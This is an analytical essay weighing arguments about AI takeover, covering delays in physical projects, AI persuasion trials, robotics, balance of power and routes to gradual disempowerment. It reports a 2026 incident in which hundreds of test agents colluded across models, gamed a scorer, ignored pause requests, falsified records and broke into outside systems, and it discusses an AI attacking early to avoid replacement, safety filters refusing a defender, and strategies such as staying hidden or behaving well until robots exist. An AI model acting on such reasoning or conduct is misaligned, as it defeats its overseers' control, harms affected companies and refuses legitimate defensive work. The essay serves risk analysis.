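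### The arithmetic of waiting

A short calculation shows how much a fixed delay matters. Let T be the time a project takes today, w the share of it that consists of waiting which thought can't shorten, and s the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The project then takes

T × (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If a 15-year project is 30% waiting, the waiting takes 4.5 years and the rest takes 10.5. Thinking ten times faster cuts the 10.5 years to about one. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the project would still take 4.5 years.

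| Share of a 15-year project that is waiting | Everything else 10× faster | Everything else 100× faster | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 30% | 5.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 60% | 9.6 years | 9.1 years | 9 years |

The first tenfold increase in speed brings most of the benefit, and further gains in intelligence hardly help. The same limit applies to AI research as long as people still do part of it, but in a weapons project the remaining work is steel production and shipping, which are harder to automate than programming.

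This is a serious problem for the boldest claims. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has described AI scientists that pack decades of innovation into months. Fitting twenty years of progress into six months requires a fortyfold speed-up, which is possible only if waiting makes up no more than 2.5% of the work. That may be realistic for software, but it seems very unlikely for aircraft, chip factories or anything that has to grow, unless the AI finds a very different way of doing the job.

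But nobody has measured w for a whole weapons programme, and 30% is only an illustration. Power is also relative. A state that could develop a new generation of weapons in 4.5 years while its enemies needed fifteen would have an enormous advantage, even though faster thinking had sped up its work by a factor of only 3.3. The arithmetic is strong evidence against a takeover within days or months, but much weaker evidence against one that takes five years.

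### How an AI might shorten the wait

A defender of the takeover argument can reply that w isn't fixed. The F-35 took fifteen years because people designed it with human budgets and working hours, and learned much of what they needed along the way. An AI wouldn't have to build a fighter jet. It could look for the route to power that needs the least testing and new machinery. If a better design removed half the waiting in the example, the project would take 2.25 years.

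It could also run many tests at once. Suppose a device has three parts, with ten options for each, and every round of tests takes six months. Settling one part at a time takes thirty tests and eighteen months, while testing every combination in a single round takes a thousand tests but only six months. Superior understanding helps here too, since it can rule out most of the combinations beforehand. Even so, the single round is likely to need more equipment, more material and more people, who might wonder what the work is for. This limits how much time an AI can save by running more tests at once if it is trying to stay hidden.

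An AI could also save time by using existing industry. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, the AI orders components from commercial suppliers and gets an unwitting human to assemble them into a tiny factory that builds far more dangerous machines. The suppliers would add little delay, but the design would be difficult because it would have to work almost on the first attempt, in a field where nobody has any data. The AI would also face a trade-off, because the methods that need the least testing are mostly those that people already understand and are best prepared for.

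The AI needs only one route to work. If there were ten independent routes to overwhelming power, each with a 5% chance of being quick enough, the chance that at least one was quick enough would be about 40%. But the routes would probably not be independent. If precision manufacture turns out to be slow for one exotic technology, it will probably be slow for most of the others, and the combined chance falls back towards 5%. A long list of possible superweapons is therefore less frightening than it looks, although adding a route that avoids manufacture altogether would raise the combined chance significantly.

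*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how well AI can pass on practical know-how to inexperienced helpers. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, but nobody taught them any laboratory technique. Their tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 had the ordinary internet. The other 77 also had the leading language models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

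Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

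The trial supports the critics to some extent. Language models were already beating experts on written biology tests, but their help did not turn novices into competent technicians. However, only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of the failures also had nothing to do with manual skill. In the task that needed the most planning, the models, which are now more than a year old, often recommended the wrong materials, and better models may not make that mistake. An AI attempting a takeover could also hire experienced technicians, who already have the skills these novices lacked, so the trial is only indirect evidence about what such an AI could do.

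### Getting people to do the work

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a takeover doesn't require superintelligence, because AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous if there were enough of them. Many copies could earn money, do research, break into computer systems and recruit human allies. The allies could rent servers and buy property for the AIs, and since humans would officially own the property, the authorities would find it hard to see what the AIs were doing.

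The AI copies in Karnofsky's argument can't make ships go faster, so they face the same delays. But there are enough of them to pursue many projects at once and deal personally with a great many people. His argument therefore depends less on brilliant inventions than on whether the AIs can find people who will work for them.

Critics also doubt that greater intelligence would bring power over the physical world. Napoleon and Genghis Khan were powerful because large numbers of people obeyed them, and they won that obedience through personal presence, oratory and a record of success. A voice on a screen might not inspire the same loyalty. If the AI used a human figurehead, it would depend on that person. If it relied on money, governments could freeze its accounts. Even Vladimir Putin, who has a state and an army, has great trouble imposing his will on a neighbouring country, and an AI would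 need considerable effort just to reach his position.

But many people have ruled without a title by influencing the official ruler, some until the ruler stopped listening and others for much longer. An AI that has talked with millions of people has also had far more practice at conversation than any politician. Researchers have tested whether such an AI is good at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about fourteen minutes, and then rated their agreement again. As a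 baseline, other participants chatted about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of practice with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and showed what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the practice, the AI still moved opinion more than the debaters did, but by a smaller margin.

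The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the humans, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without that limit and about 12 with it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims.

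In the fourth experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give money. It competed with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

But these effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers offered people in the donation experiment another chance to give and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

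Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act *against their own self-interest*, and they thought that human performance was already near the limit. The experiments don't refute this prediction, because changing an opinion about policy requires no sacrifice and many people give to charity gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could forfeit £20. The tie under equal conditions suggests that they may be right about skill in choosing words. But they seem to have underestimated what an AI can achieve through sheer quantity, which Karnofsky's copies would supply.

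Persuading someone to donate twenty pence is much easier than recruiting armed followers. An AI planning a takeover would need people who stay loyal for years, take risks and keep secrets, and no experiment with paid strangers comes close to testing whether it could recruit them. The fading of the persuasive effect matters less if the AI can repeat the conversation every day, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots each week. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to influence, and that few people outside a paid study will argue with a machine for fourteen minutes.

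The self-interest condition may also be less important than it sounds. Most of the people who build data centres, write software or guard warehouses do it for wages, and an AI with money could pay them. They wouldn't have to be devoted to it, or even know who their employer was. The person whose judgement matters most might be a single auditor who decides whether a system is safe to keep running, so persuasion is more worrying when aimed at a few well-chosen people than as a means of raising an army.

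### Can an AI attack the industry it depends on?

Even if the AI finds helpers, its hardware has to keep working. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* says this requires electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains, many of them fragile. The article argues that a truly intelligent system might see that destroying all this would be self-defeating.

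This objection is convincing against a sudden extermination. An AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop running, unless it already had machines that could replace them. The objection is much less convincing against a takeover. Conquerors have usually wanted farms and workshops to keep producing, and an AI that controlled governments or payrolls could leave the technicians at their posts. If hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on the AI, people also couldn't switch it off without hurting themselves. Even against extermination, the objection holds only if the AI aims to go on existing and calculates correctly, and a badly designed system might do neither.

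Estimates of how long the dependence would last are rough. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop, and assumes that robot arms could work at the same speed. If every shop built another each year, one shop would become about a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty. A commenter on the post objected that a modern machine shop needs much more complicated inputs than the estimate allows for, such as tool bits. The shop would also need electronics, and chips are among the hardest things to make.

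Designers of self-replicating space probes face an extreme version of this problem, since a probe can't order spare parts. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist accepts that physics allows such machines, but doubts whether each one could collect enough usable energy to keep its whole production chain running faster than things wear out. The metallurgist asks whether anyone has worked out the full process for making even simple iron parts from raw asteroid-like material, and whether there is any way to insulate wires and package chips without organic materials. An AI on Earth would have it much easier, with mines, oil, scrap metal and existing factories around it. But it would still have to close every gap in the chain before it could do without people, because a single missing component could stop everything.

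Robots are improving quickly. According to DonanımHaber's *The Economist yazdı*, a Turkish summary of an article in The Economist, the average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded a robotics laboratory in California, thinks robots could copy themselves in less than two years. He has an obvious stake in the field, and a robot that performs a task once may be far from doing it reliably hundreds of times a day for years.

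People who expect superintelligence very soon don't necessarily expect robots to arrive with it. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, told an interviewer in November 2026 that he expected broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027. Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) reports that he thought mass unemployment would come much later, because it takes time to put AI to work across the economy and to build the robots. If he is right, there will be a period in which AI outperforms the best experts in almost every field but still needs people to do physical work.

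Human companies could shorten that period. If they had already built a hundred thousand automated workshops, yearly doubling would bring the number to a million in a little over three years instead of twenty. An AI with hostile aims would therefore have good reason to be useful and patient while its owners built the machines that could replace them. Its good behaviour in those years would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

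## Would rivals and defenders stop it, and what danger is left if they do?

While an AI waits for its owners to build the machines it needs, everyone else gains time too. Other companies and governments will have capable AI by then, and some may notice what is happening. The premise of resistance is that none of them stops the leading system in time. Critics reply that powerful actors usually face opposition from other powerful actors, and that takeover stories tend to leave out what the other side would do.

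### The case for a balance of power

No one can beat today's best chess software alone, but a player using a strong program of her own has a roughly even game. Lee, in an essay for Understanding AI, expects people facing a superintelligence to be able to use AI in the same way. Someone who suspected a chatbot of trying to take over the world could ask another chatbot how to defend herself.

A company might keep its best system to itself, but Lee thinks it would waste most of the system's value that way. A single AI can't use all the available computing power efficiently, just as sixty men can't dig a hole in one second if one man needs sixty seconds. The owner therefore has to run many copies for different customers, which limits what any one copy can accumulate.

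In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies similar reasoning to the ending of *AI 2027* that Kaveh criticised. In that ending, Consensus-1 uses biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's barely change. Yet in the same scenario, cures for cancer and even ageing arrive by 2029, a year before everyone dies. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect new viruses.

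Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, prompt warning and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it eighteenfold, which he thinks would stop even measles. One person with measles infects about fifteen others in a population without immunity, so that cut would bring the figure just below one and the outbreak would die out. A tenfold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, would leave it at 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading. The factors also multiply only if nearly everybody has all three kinds of protection.

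Buterin still thinks an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he argues that the attack might partly fail, and that an AI already in a comfortable position would have a lot to lose by trying.

He expects software to favour the defender in the end as well. An attacker will find plenty of bugs while it alone has a superhuman bug-finder, but once everybody has one, developers will run it on their own code before release, and few flaws will remain in the critical parts. He admits that he is more optimistic about this than most cybersecurity experts.

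Buterin's argument that defenders could stop the leading AI depends on three conditions. The people or machines in charge of physical security in different places must not all be controlled by that AI. It must not be able to break into everyone's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. A simple calculation shows how much variety among the defenders matters. Suppose the AI has to overcome ten defence systems and has an 80% chance against each. If the systems are independent, it defeats all ten about 11% of the time. If all ten run the same software from the same supplier, the figure is close to 80%. An AI would have to defeat nearly all the systems to control the world, though it could do damage by defeating just one.

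The argument's weak point is its assumption that nobody has a large lead. Buterin himself says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. An AI three months behind the leader could be a serious opponent or a useless one, depending on how fast AI is improving by then. Doubts that one AI would gain a large lead and doubts that it could overcome resistance are therefore largely the same doubt, and a critic can't count them as two separate reasons for confidence.

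### Failed attempts as warnings

Another argument for balance is that the first AI to try a takeover would probably be bad at it. AIs that want control but can't get it should appear earlier and in greater numbers than AIs that can. Each failure would alarm the public, bring money into safety research and show defenders what to look for. If the difficulty of a takeover rises faster than AIs' abilities, no AI will ever succeed.

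An AI might attack before it was ready because it expected to be replaced. Suppose it thinks an attack would have a 10% chance of success now and a 60% chance in a year, but also thinks there is a 90% chance that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 6% chance overall, so it does better to attack now. Such an attack would fail nine times out of ten, and the failure would warn people.

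This reasoning weakens if the AI expects its successor to share its aims, since it can then leave the job to the successor. The reasoning also assumes that the scare will make companies much more careful. They will probably keep building stronger AIs afterward, and defeating a weak one does nothing by itself to stop those.

### Self-interest as a restraint

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that even if defence fails, the AI may gain more by not taking everything. He accepts much of the pessimists' case by assuming that the AI gives human welfare no weight, wants resources, and, in most of his cases, is far too strong for any government to punish. It needs zinc, for example, which humans own.

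If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc it needs instead of stealing it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI will therefore limit how much it takes so that they don't move. If people have nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything this year will produce little next year.

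For that last case, let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, and s the smaller amount it gets in each later year, once people have stopped producing much. Let T be what it gets every year if it takes only a moderate share, as a kind of tax. The discount factor δ (delta) measures its patience: at δ = 0.9, zinc next year is worth 90% as much to the AI as zinc today. Taxing beats plunder if

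δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 100, T at 30 and s at 10, the AI prefers to tax whenever δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a machine without a natural lifespan to be quite patient. Some safety researchers want to make AIs care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire by leading an AI that would have taxed people to plunder them instead.

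An AI that gets only one chance to steal still can't take what people haven't produced yet. In Thompson's bleakest case, people produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is short-sighted. He mentions collusion among the AIs as one way people could lose their exit.

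That conclusion is somewhat too cheerful, because the model assumes that T is larger than s, so the AI does better with people at work than without them. Suppose instead that the AI can remove people and put machines on the same land that yield R every year. If R is at least as large as T, the AI gets more in the first year and no less in any later year, so it replaces people however patient it is. With R at 50 in the example, no value of δ protects them. If replacing people causes losses at first, patience makes replacement more likely, because a patient AI will accept them for the sake of later returns.

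Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything gains by leaving the zinc to them if its computing power is worth more elsewhere. That is a good reason to let people work. But people also use land, food and energy, and an AI that wants those more than zinc has no reason to let people keep them.

Some of the outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe are also grim. He says outright that enslavement fits his model, and that an AI might feed, heal and educate the people it owns because this raises their output. People who pay a permanent tax they can't refuse or escape have already suffered a takeover. The model gives reasons to doubt that an AI would plunder or exterminate people, but few reasons to doubt other kinds of takeover.

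### How the balance could fail

Lee and Buterin both assume that the defenders' AIs will defend them. Lee's chess player can trust her program because it doesn't care who wins. But Lee expects a company to run many copies of one model. If training has given that model an aim its developers didn't intend, all the copies probably have it, including any that the company uses to defend against the others.

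AIs from different companies may have more reason to oppose one another, but rivals can also make deals. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal that harms humanity and design a joint successor, Consensus-1.

Attackers may also move faster than defenders. Buterin expects software to become nearly flawless eventually, but a takeover could happen before then. Defenders have to fit filters and update machines across whole countries, which is the same kind of slow physical work that limits the attacker. If the AI behaves well until it acts, they may also not notice the threat in time.

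For years people argued about collusion and detection mostly from analogies. In July 2026 they got a real case to argue about.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't know whose AI it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were involved.

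OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the incident began. The company was testing how well several models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products, could find and exploit security flaws. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, on an isolated virtual computer. But many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

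The agents should not have been able to discuss anything, but some discovered that they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software, and that they could reach the internet through it.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board.

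The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Within hours they found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify cheaters. They hoped data on Hugging Face's servers would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

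The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to risk their own tasks on experiments that might help the rest. But agents also got in the way of one another's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause.

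The attack peaked on 11 July. By the next morning, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that investigators identified. The search had also produced little of use, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week with the help of AI-based monitoring. It fixed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with anything it offers to the public.

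Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. The company began stopping the tests that day, connected the tests to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and later quarantined the research model.

### Collusion and detection

The agents joined in readily, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on AIs to check each other. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering speed, over 90% soon took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another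 agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. About 5% of the agents involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, so the agents cooperated across different models, although both models came from the same company.

The incident also weakens two of Lee's arguments. The first is that ChatGPT can't plan very far ahead because it starts afresh with every conversation. The July agents got around the limits on any one run by leaving notes for others, and the chief coordinator took over a dossier of research from the agent that had started the board. The second argument dates from 2024, when Lee imagined a science chatbot that suggests breaking into somebody else's data centre to finish an experiment sooner. He saw no reason why anyone would give it the power to do so itself. Two years later agents did something very similar, although nobody had meant to give them that power.

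Some evidence also supports a milder reading. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents called the operation unethical and left, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from copying private data. Agents falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, but the falsifications that the investigators saw were only tests aimed at tricking the automatic scorer. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

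Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the detailed reports came out, cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. By that standard, the July agents misbehaved but were not rogue. Alexander still considers the incident a textbook case of misalignment, because the danger was always that an AI would pursue its task in ways its developers never intended. That seems right, but the incident was not an attempted takeover, and we can infer little from the agents' behaviour, good or bad, about what they would do with the world at stake.

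How well the defenders did varied by company. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and its AI tools analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days. Lee and Buterin would have predicted this, except that safety filters blocked the company's first requests to leading commercial models because the filters couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The user in Lee's argument, who asks one chatbot for protection against another, may therefore be refused. The incident also seems to strengthen Buterin's warning against keeping powerful models out of defenders' hands.

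OpenAI did much worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company, by its own account, failed to act on several warning signs. The agents left their first note to one another on 12 May, 68 days before the security alert. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know about the board or didn't understand its importance. Their staff rebuilt the damaged service, which happened to erase the board, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. OpenAI has systems that monitor its models' written reasoning, but none was running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

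It also isn't clear that defenders ended the attack. The agents' activity had already peaked when Hugging Face responded, and it fell largely because their runs had ended. An AI that could run indefinitely would not have stopped for that reason.

Even the investigators had to rely on an AI they couldn't fully trust. The transcripts often ran to millions of words, too long for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

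All this is strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes cooperate on a large scale against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence that defenders catch such attempts. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and attempts that nobody notices never become public. Alexander asks how many similar incidents may have happened without anyone outside the companies hearing of them.

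The incident did have an effect as a warning. OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and made monitoring compulsory when its most capable models use tools in tests. Staff are now expected to pause the activity that set off a most severe alert if they can't establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. Two members of Congress proposed a law that would require AI companies to be able to switch their systems off quickly, though Alexander isn't sure the break-in was the reason. The small signs in May had changed almost nothing. The response to a break-in at another company supports the argument from failed attempts, but it also shows how serious an incident may have to be before people act on it. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last.

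### If no single AI can win

Even if the critics are right that no single AI could overcome all its rivals, some other routes to catastrophe would remain. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* AI risks, which lead to catastrophe through one abrupt event, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. The objections about lead, power and resistance apply mostly to decisive risks, and they don't rule out all of those.

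One danger that remains is a takeover by many AIs. Karnofsky's version involves large numbers of AIs of roughly human ability. No system has to be far ahead of the others, so it doesn't depend on the premise of lead. The premises of power and resistance must still hold for the AIs as a group, and the AIs must act together, or at least not defend people against each other. Lee suspects that such scenarios rest on an intuition that AIs will be greedy and ambitious like people. The July agents showed that AIs can cooperate without either trait, since hundreds of them worked together because they were stuck on similar tasks. But a takeover would require much longer cooperation on much harder work, and agents that obstructed each other within days may not be capable of that.

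People could also seize power with the help of AI, a danger that Tom Davidson and colleagues examined in 2025. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. If machines can do their jobs, a small group needs the consent of far fewer people. This would not be a takeover by AI, and it works best with AI that does exactly what its owners want. But it still depends on the premises of lead, power and resistance. The group must have much better AI than its opponents, be able to turn it into force, and meet no effective opposition from courts, soldiers or voters. The usual objections to the premise of lead are less reassuring here, because a government that already commands an army needs to be far ahead only of its own citizens, not of every laboratory in the world.

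In other accounts, AI doesn't need to seize control. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will willingly give AI control of important systems. It gives the example of two investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other just follows the AI. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the careless firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often. If a hospital uses AI to save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred, proposing to remove it sounds like proposing to let a hundred patients die each week.

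The essay casts equal doubt on whether people could switch everything off in an emergency. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A shutdown to stop an AI would have to last much longer and involve rival countries, and many people would deny that there was any danger.

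The claim that nobody ever goes backwards is too strong. OpenAI halted expensive research after July, though no patients depended on it. Lee also thinks people can leave tactics to a machine and keep the important decisions, as the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. MIRI's essay replies that a superintelligence would be most useful for plans too complicated for people to follow, and a person who approves a plan without understanding it has little control. The outcome probably depends on how often AI makes expensive mistakes, because firms that lose money by trusting it will go back to checking its work.

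This route doesn't require one system to be far ahead, although the essay predicts that the most capable system will be in use nearly everywhere. People give the AI the power it needs, so resistance matters only if they later try to take back control. The route still requires the AI's aims to conflict with human control or survival.

*Gradual disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, doesn't require even that. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, who may lose their influence without any AI planning it. This requires none of the disputed premises, but it does require AI to become better or cheaper than people at most of what institutions need them for. Hanania's observation that jobs and daily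 life have changed little is some evidence that the process hasn't got far. The outcome isn't certain either. Governments that live on oil revenue also depend less on their citizens' work, and many are unaccountable, but Norway's is not.

| Route to catastrophe | Is one side far ahead? | Does AI provide the means to overpower people? | Must resistance fail? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
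| Takeover by many AIs | No | Yes, as a group | Yes | AIs that act together |
| People seizing power with AI | Yes, perhaps only within one country | Yes | Yes | AI that obeys the group |
| Handing over control willingly | No | Yes, but people supply them | Only if people try to take control back | AI whose aims conflict with human control or survival |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | AI that replaces people in most roles |
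| Accumulating smaller harms | No | No | No | Harm that builds up faster than societies can repair it |

A balance of power does little against the last three routes and could make them more likely. In MIRI's example, a careful trading firm stops checking because it has a competitor. A company or an army with a comfortable lead can keep people in charge of its decisions much more easily than one whose rival is three months behind. Wide access to strong AI lets victims such as Hugging Face defend themselves, but it also lets more people launch attacks. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to match the abilities of the July agents soon.

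## What an outsider's rebuttal can and cannot show

Several critics object to the same few paragraphs of *AI 2027*, in which Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories and then kills almost everyone with engineered germs. Kaveh doubts the factories, and Buterin doubts the germs. Even if both are completely right and events could never happen that way, how much this should reassure anybody depends on what the story was for.

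### Predictions and illustrations

If the story is a *prediction* that events will go roughly as described, every added detail makes it less likely, because all the details have to come true. A story with ten details, each with an 80% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have, has about an 11% chance as a whole. Yet people tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters asked about a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland gave higher estimates than those asked about a break for any reason. Details such as drones and chemical sprays can make extinction feel more likely in the same way, so critics have good reason to distrust a vivid story.

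If the story is an *illustration*, it is meant to show only that at least one path to the outcome exists. Suppose a locksmith tells a homeowner that a burglar could climb in through the bathroom window, and she measures the window and finds that it's too small. The locksmith's example was wrong, but the back door may still be open, and a burglar who had planned to use the window will try the door instead. By contrast, if a fifth of house fires started in the kitchen, a fireproof kitchen would prevent about a fifth of fires, because preventing a fire there doesn't make one more likely in another room. An AI that wanted control would look for another path, like the burglar, so closing one path reduces the danger by less than that path's share.

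A critic achieves much more by refuting many illustrative stories for the same reason. If every story fails because the AI needs factories it can't build unnoticed, that reason probably also applies to stories nobody has written yet, and the critic has found a problem with the premise of power.

Before *AI 2027* appeared, Lee complained in Understanding AI that tales of AI doom "purport to be predictions". Pinker (2026) makes the same complaint about *AI 2027* in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, calling it a forecast and "not just a thought experiment", and pointing out that its authors named 2027 as their single most likely year. He is right that they meant it seriously. But people can forecast the general course of events without expecting any particular detail, and the most likely year can still be unlikely. If someone spreads their expectations over twenty years, the peak year may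 get only 10%. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count against their forecast, but not heavily.

Pinker had earlier made a better version of the objection. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people worried about AI build long chains of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is an objection to the argument and not just to a story, and multiplying the probabilities is fair here because a single-AI takeover needs all five premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 33% chance, and at 50% each it has a 3% chance. So a critic can weaken the argument a lot by making several premises doubtful without refuting any of them. However, the calculation covers only one route to catastrophe, and it goes wrong if the critic treats the premises as unrelated,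 because an AI with an enormous lead would find it easier both to gain power and to overcome resistance.

### Moves that nobody can name

Some defenders of the takeover argument prefer not to defend any particular scenario. Yudkowsky has long used an analogy to chess. A beginner playing the best chess program can be sure he'll lose, but he can't say how, because he would have to be as good as the program to name the winning moves. Similarly, people may be unable to think of a convincing way for a superintelligence to win only because they aren't superintelligent. On this view, refuting every published scenario would prove almost nothing.

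A beginner facing a chess program is right to expect defeat, because such programs have beaten strong players in countless games under fixed rules. We have no similar evidence about a superintelligence, since none has ever competed against humanity. The starting position also matters. The best program would lose to a competent club player if it started with only its king and pawns, and an AI without land, factories or an army may be closer to that position than to an equal game.

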